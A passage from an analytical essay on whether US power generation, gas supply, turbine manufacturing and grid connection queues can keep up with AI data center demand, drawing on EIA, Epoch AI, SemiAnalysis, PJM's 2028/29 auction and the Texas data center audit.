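This removes the contradiction, but it would mean data centers account for almost all the growth in US generation, which doesn't fit the sales figures. Sales to the commercial group, which includes offices and shops as well as data centers, grew 3.3%, or about 50 TWh over a full year. Falling use elsewhere in the group could offset some of the growth from data centers, but probably not half of it.

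On-site plants may account for some of the rest. Electricity that a data center generates for itself does not appear in utility sales. EIA's total for all plants should include any on-site plant of at least 1 MW, but EIA can miss new ones or learn of them late, and its forecast suggests it may be doing so. EIA expects generation in the electric power sector, which excludes plants that firms run mainly for their own use, to rise by about 115 TWh in 2026. It expects generation from all plants to rise by almost exactly the same amount. The forecast therefore implies almost no growth in firms' own generation, although data centers in Texas alone now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, according to Thomas. However, most of that capacity is not yet running, and specialist power companies own some of it, so EIA may count that part in the electric power sector.

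SemiAnalysis's estimate may also be too high. The Lawrence Berkeley range implies that data center electricity use will grow by 30 to 81 TWh a year between 2023 and 2028. Commercial electricity sales rose by 43 TWh in 2025 and are now rising by about 50 TWh a year. Even if data centers accounted for all of that increase, their growth would be in the lower half of the range.

### The case that forecasts are inflated

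Forecasters have greatly overestimated computing's electricity demand before. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the claim relied on an estimate of the internet's electricity use that was about eight times too high. In 2023, data centers used 4.4% of US electricity.

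The 1999 forecast failed partly because its starting point was wrong. This is less of a danger now, because an error of a factor of 1.4 in Epoch's estimates would be much smaller than the earlier factor of eight, and anyone can count the cooling units at a 1 GW site from above.

Efficiency gains are a better reason to doubt the projections. US data centers used about 60 TWh a year in the mid-2010s, and that figure hardly grew even though they were doing far more computing. Operators had moved work from small, wasteful server rooms into large data centers that needed much less cooling. Anyone forecasting power use from computing demand alone would have predicted a surge that did not happen.

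Operators can't repeat most of that gain. Epoch assumes by default that cooling and other overhead add 20% to the peak power of a site run by a large cloud company such as Google, and 40% elsewhere. Removing the overhead completely would save 17–29% of a site's power, which is less than five months of growth at the current rate. Chips can still improve a great deal, but site power has doubled every ten months despite efficiency gains of 40% a year. Demand would flatten only if chips improved much faster than that or companies bought fewer of them.

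Companies might well do the latter. Epoch reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, and Epoch concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But growth of 2.3 times a year at the largest sites quickly becomes expensive. At Abilene's price, a 28 GW site would cost about $1 trillion if all 28 GW were for computing.

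Even so, developers have connected substantial load since 2024. The largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 now has eighteen times as many. Developers have built most of what Epoch expected for 2026, though a few months late. When OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the site, so the project continued.

That record supports forecasts one or two years ahead, which can be based on counts of buildings, but it gives much less support to forecasts for 2030. The five largest sites on Epoch's list of planned data centers will together have about 9 GW for computing when complete, and the last of them is due in 2028.

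## Whether supply can grow fast enough

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could power these clusters with natural gas. *Situational Awareness* puts output from the Marcellus and Utica shales, around Pennsylvania, at about 36 billion cubic feet a day. Simple generators would turn that into just under 150 GW of continuous power. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam, would produce 250 GW from the same gas. A 100 GW cluster would need about 24 billion cubic feet a day with simple generators, or about 14.4 billion with combined-cycle plants.

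The essay's figures for the number of wells are lower than its own assumptions imply. Those assumptions are that a new well yields 0.01 billion cubic feet a day and 20 billion over its lifetime, and that a rig drills three wells a month.

| For 100 GW | Essay | Combined-cycle plants | Simple generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wells | 1,200 | 1,440 | 2,400 |
| Drilling time with 40 rigs | 10 months | 12 months | 20 months |
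| Replacement wells per month | 2 | 22 | 36 |

Generating 100 GW from 1,200 wells would require plants that are about 66% efficient, slightly better than the best combined-cycle plants. The replacement figure is too low by a factor of more than ten. Keeping production steady would take 7 to 12 rigs instead of one, and more at first, because a shale well's output falls fastest in its early years.

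There is still enough fuel. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, twice as many as the calculation uses, and even 24 billion cubic feet a day is a third of US shale production in 2020. Moving the gas is harder. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which can carry 2 billion cubic feet a day out of the region, took about ten years from proposal to operation. A cluster far from the wells would need 7 to 12 pipelines of that size. Developers can avoid most of this pipeline construction by building near the gas.

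### Turbines

Aschenbrenner expected generating equipment to be harder to supply than fuel. He assumed companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years for under $1,000 per kW, or about $100 billion for 100 GW. Neither the build time nor the cost matches the 2026 market.

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens had almost 70 GW on order and lead times of three years or more. Those orders come from around the world, so only part of the equipment will go to the United States. A developer who ordered from Siemens today would get a turbine in late 2029 at the earliest and would still have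 to install it. Two years may be a fair estimate for construction alone, but it doesn't include the wait for the turbine.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* that turbine prices have risen 50%. The turbine is only part of a plant's cost, and the rest has become more expensive too. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, said in 2025 that a gas plant would cost $2,400 per kW, up from $785 in 2022. At that price, 100 GW of plants would cost $240 billion. The delay matters more than the extra $140 billion, which would add at most 14% to the cost of a cluster that Aschenbrenner already priced at $1 trillion or more.

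All three large gas turbine makers are expanding production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But SemiAnalysis has warned that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful about building new factories.

### How a 1 GW site gets power

A developer who wants 1 GW from the grid first requests a connection. The grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand with the new site included to find which lines and substations would overload, then quotes a price for the upgrades. If the developer decides to continue, a second study covers the physical connection. The utility starts the upgrades only after both sides sign an agreement.

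The best figures are for power plants, which go through a similar process in a separate queue. Chris Gillett's Works in Progress essay *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives a median of 34 months from request to agreement for agreements signed in 2023. The whole wait for a connection grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

The queue is slow partly because joining it is cheap. Many requests are speculative or duplicates, and developers have withdrawn 72% of those submitted since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue, because they assumed upgrades that the withdrawn project would have paid for. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Many operators now study projects in groups, which reduces the problem.

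Equipment shortages can also delay new supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers in time. The developer may have posted large financial guarantees by then, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late. Siemens plans to expand its transformer production by 50%, but only by 2030.

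Power plants also have to meet demand when it peaks, on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. Grid operators therefore discount each plant's capacity according to how likely it is to be running when supply is tightest. SemiAnalysis estimates that, by this measure, the United States adds barely 15 GW a year to serve homes and factories as well as data centers. The firm expects data centers alone to add 21 GW of demand in 2026.

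### The PJM auction

The clearest official evidence of a shortage at peak hours comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or parts of 13 states, mainly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a future year. In July 2026 it bought supply for the year starting in June 2028. Counting the supply that utilities arrange for themselves, the region secured 149,182 MW, 6,831 MW (4.4%) short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026).

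PJM sets the requirement high enough that supply should fall short only once in ten years. It will have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak demand, against a target of 20%, so a shortfall in the auction doesn't necessarily mean blackouts. But the previous auction also fell short, by about 6,500 MW, and the whole region had never missed the requirement before these two auctions.

New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW. By PJM's planning ratio, that would support about 560 MW of extra peak demand, just over half the demand of a 1 GW data center.

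Part of the shortage comes from the auction's design. PJM held it 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left too little time to build a large plant in response. The price also hit a cap of $325 per MW per day. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment and supply. Demand is also a large cause of the shortage. Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. After the auction, PJM planned a special purchase of extra supply for September and another regular auction for December.

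### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process of ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, with about 90% of that for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers must disclose how much of their power they will supply themselves, how much water they will use, what public subsidies they receive and who owns the project.

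The order delayed ERCOT's first group study of large projects. About 300 large data centers in the state could face delays, but many others fall outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

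The requests cannot all be for real projects. If Texas connected every data center in the queue and each ran at full power, they would use about 3,740 TWh a year, or 84% of what US power plants generated in 2025. The queue had roughly tripled in ten months, from 143.5 GW in October 2025. The pause is therefore better evidence of an overloaded queue than of a lack of power plants, though a developer with a finished building has to wait either way.

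In October 2026, a Goldman Sachs banker called power "probably the forever bottleneck" (Mills, 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*). The bank counted 86 data center projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January, and it linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Those cases show that local opposition can stop or delay data centers, but they are weak evidence of a national electricity shortage.

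### Energy or delivery

Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to them. Operators build grids for a peak that lasts a few hours a year. In Texas, 42% of capacity sat unused half the time in 2024. Nationwide, about 2,600 GW of proposed plants and batteries are waiting to connect, more than twice the grid's current capacity. He estimates that PJM's 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in its queue for years had been connected.

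SemiAnalysis disagrees and expects generation itself to be a major bottleneck. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Gillett is mostly talking about energy over the year and SemiAnalysis about capacity at the peak. Plants that are idle on a mild April night don't provide spare capacity on an August afternoon. Slow connections are also one reason so little new capacity is available at the peak, so speeding them up would help with both problems.

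Gillett would auction places in a faster queue, so that developers with serious projects could pay to go first. He would also let new plants connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, provided they switch off when lines are full. Texas already connects plants this way, which is a large part of why its queue for power plants moves faster than any other. But the grid operator can't count on those plants at peak demand, when PJM is short of supply.

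### What power costs an AI company

Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that AI companies can avoid a power bottleneck because they can pay for supply that other customers would find too expensive.

A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 million MWh, which costs about $456 million at $52 per MWh. Building the site costs about $26 billion at Abilene's price, including chips, or $5.2 billion a year spread over five years. Electricity is therefore about 8% of the combined annual cost, and doubling its price would raise that cost by only 8%. A month's delay leaves about $430 million of the investment idle, almost as much as a year's electricity costs. If the chips are already there, opening one month earlier is worth paying nearly double for power for a whole year.

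At PJM's capped price, a 1 GW data center's share of the capacity bill would be about $110 million a year, which is also small on this scale.

Epoch AI's argument is strong for one company with one site, but weaker for an industry that wants to add tens of gigawatts a year. However much a buyer pays, it can't get a turbine before the factory has room to build it. In the short run, a company that outbids everyone else mostly shifts the shortage onto other customers. Data centers account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions, and households pay part of that. Voters who see their bills rise can block the next site, and companies can't solve that by paying more for electricity.

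### On-site power

The most popular way to get around grid limits is to generate power at the data center. xAI did this in Memphis in 2024, when its new site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company brought in 422 MW of gas turbines and ran the site on them for months while it waited for a bigger connection.

SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Developers can avoid the long waiting lists for big turbines by buying reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, from companies such as Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, from Bloom Energy. SemiAnalysis reports that getting round the limits on turbine supply "proved far easier than many had feared". The firm has an interest in the subject because it sells the energy and data center models behind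 its forecast, but these suppliers have won orders.

On-site power also has drawbacks. A site with no grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and repairs, and Gillett notes that grid power is on average cheaper and more reliable. Small engines and turbines also burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. A 1 GW site running on gas all year would emit roughly 3 to 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the efficiency of its generators.

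Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so operators need air permits. xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had one, and residents and environmental groups fought the project. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Permits for on-site gas are easier to get in Texas, where several developers are planning sites of 5 GW or more.

SemiAnalysis forecasts 50 GW or more of on-site equipment a year for 2029, and at that rate even fuel would become hard to supply. Doubling 2020's shale production over a decade would add 7 billion cubic feet a day each year. Each year's increase could fuel about 49 GW of new combined-cycle plants or 29 GW of simple generators, but only if other gas customers got none of it.

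### Flexible load

A data center can also connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when supply is short. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load this would make room for. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in the 22 largest US grid areas, which cover about 95% of national peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's existing seasonal peak. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of that load's yearly energy.

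| Share of yearly energy given up | Room for new load | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

The load in the middle row is almost exactly that of Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster. Most power cuts would be partial, and the average one would last about two hours. During a cut, a site could switch to batteries or backup generators, or slow its chips down. If it instead lost 0.5% of its computing, it would waste about $26 million a year per GW (0.5% of the $5.2 billion above), far less than the value of opening even a month earlier.

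The estimate is still a ceiling. It is based on total demand in each area and doesn't model individual power lines, so a particular site might have no room at all. It also assumes that existing plants could run many more hours, which is harder for old coal plants. The room can only be used once, and at the pace SemiAnalysis forecasts, new data centers would fill 98 GW in about three years. Operators also have to offer terms that customers will accept, and PJM was still developing its version in July 2026.

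### Training across several sites

Developers could also split a training run between sites, as in the 10 GW run across a dozen sites that Epoch AI outlined in October 2025. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model, average them and start the next step.

When training is split across sites, the distance between them causes less delay than the amount of data they exchange. Light crosses 5,000 km of optical fiber in about 25 milliseconds. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a site would need 16 seconds to send 20 terabytes of changes over a link of 10 terabits per second. Developers can buy more fiber or exchange changes less often, though exchanging them too rarely can make training less effective. A fault at one site can also delay the others.

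This is only a limited help with power. Each of the twelve sites would need its own grid connection or generators and more than 800 MW, about what Abilene has for computing. Spreading out the run mainly lets a developer use spare capacity in twelve places when no single place has 10 GW available.

### Chips or power in 2026

Industry leaders have given conflicting accounts of whether chips or power will run short first. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in storage that he couldn't plug in because he lacked finished buildings near power. Two months later, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that he had asked cloud companies about their electricity supply, and that they had told him to worry about chips instead because TSMC's production was the bottleneck. Customers have a reason to tell a supplier to make more, but they would have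 less reason if they expected the chips to sit in storage.

Epoch AI's totals fit Wei's account slightly better. The world had about 30 GW of AI data centers at the start of 2026, which was probably enough for all the chips sold by then, since those needed at least 25 GW. The margin is small, so some companies could easily have had too many chips while others had too few. But there is no sign of a large worldwide stockpile of chips sitting unused for lack of electricity.

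In the United States, power will probably become the tighter limit after 2026. SemiAnalysis finds that the grid still serves most data centers, but that its spare capacity at peak hours is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. If data center additions grow steadily toward SemiAnalysis's 2030 forecast, they will reach about 30 GW in 2027, twice the firm capacity the country now adds in a year.
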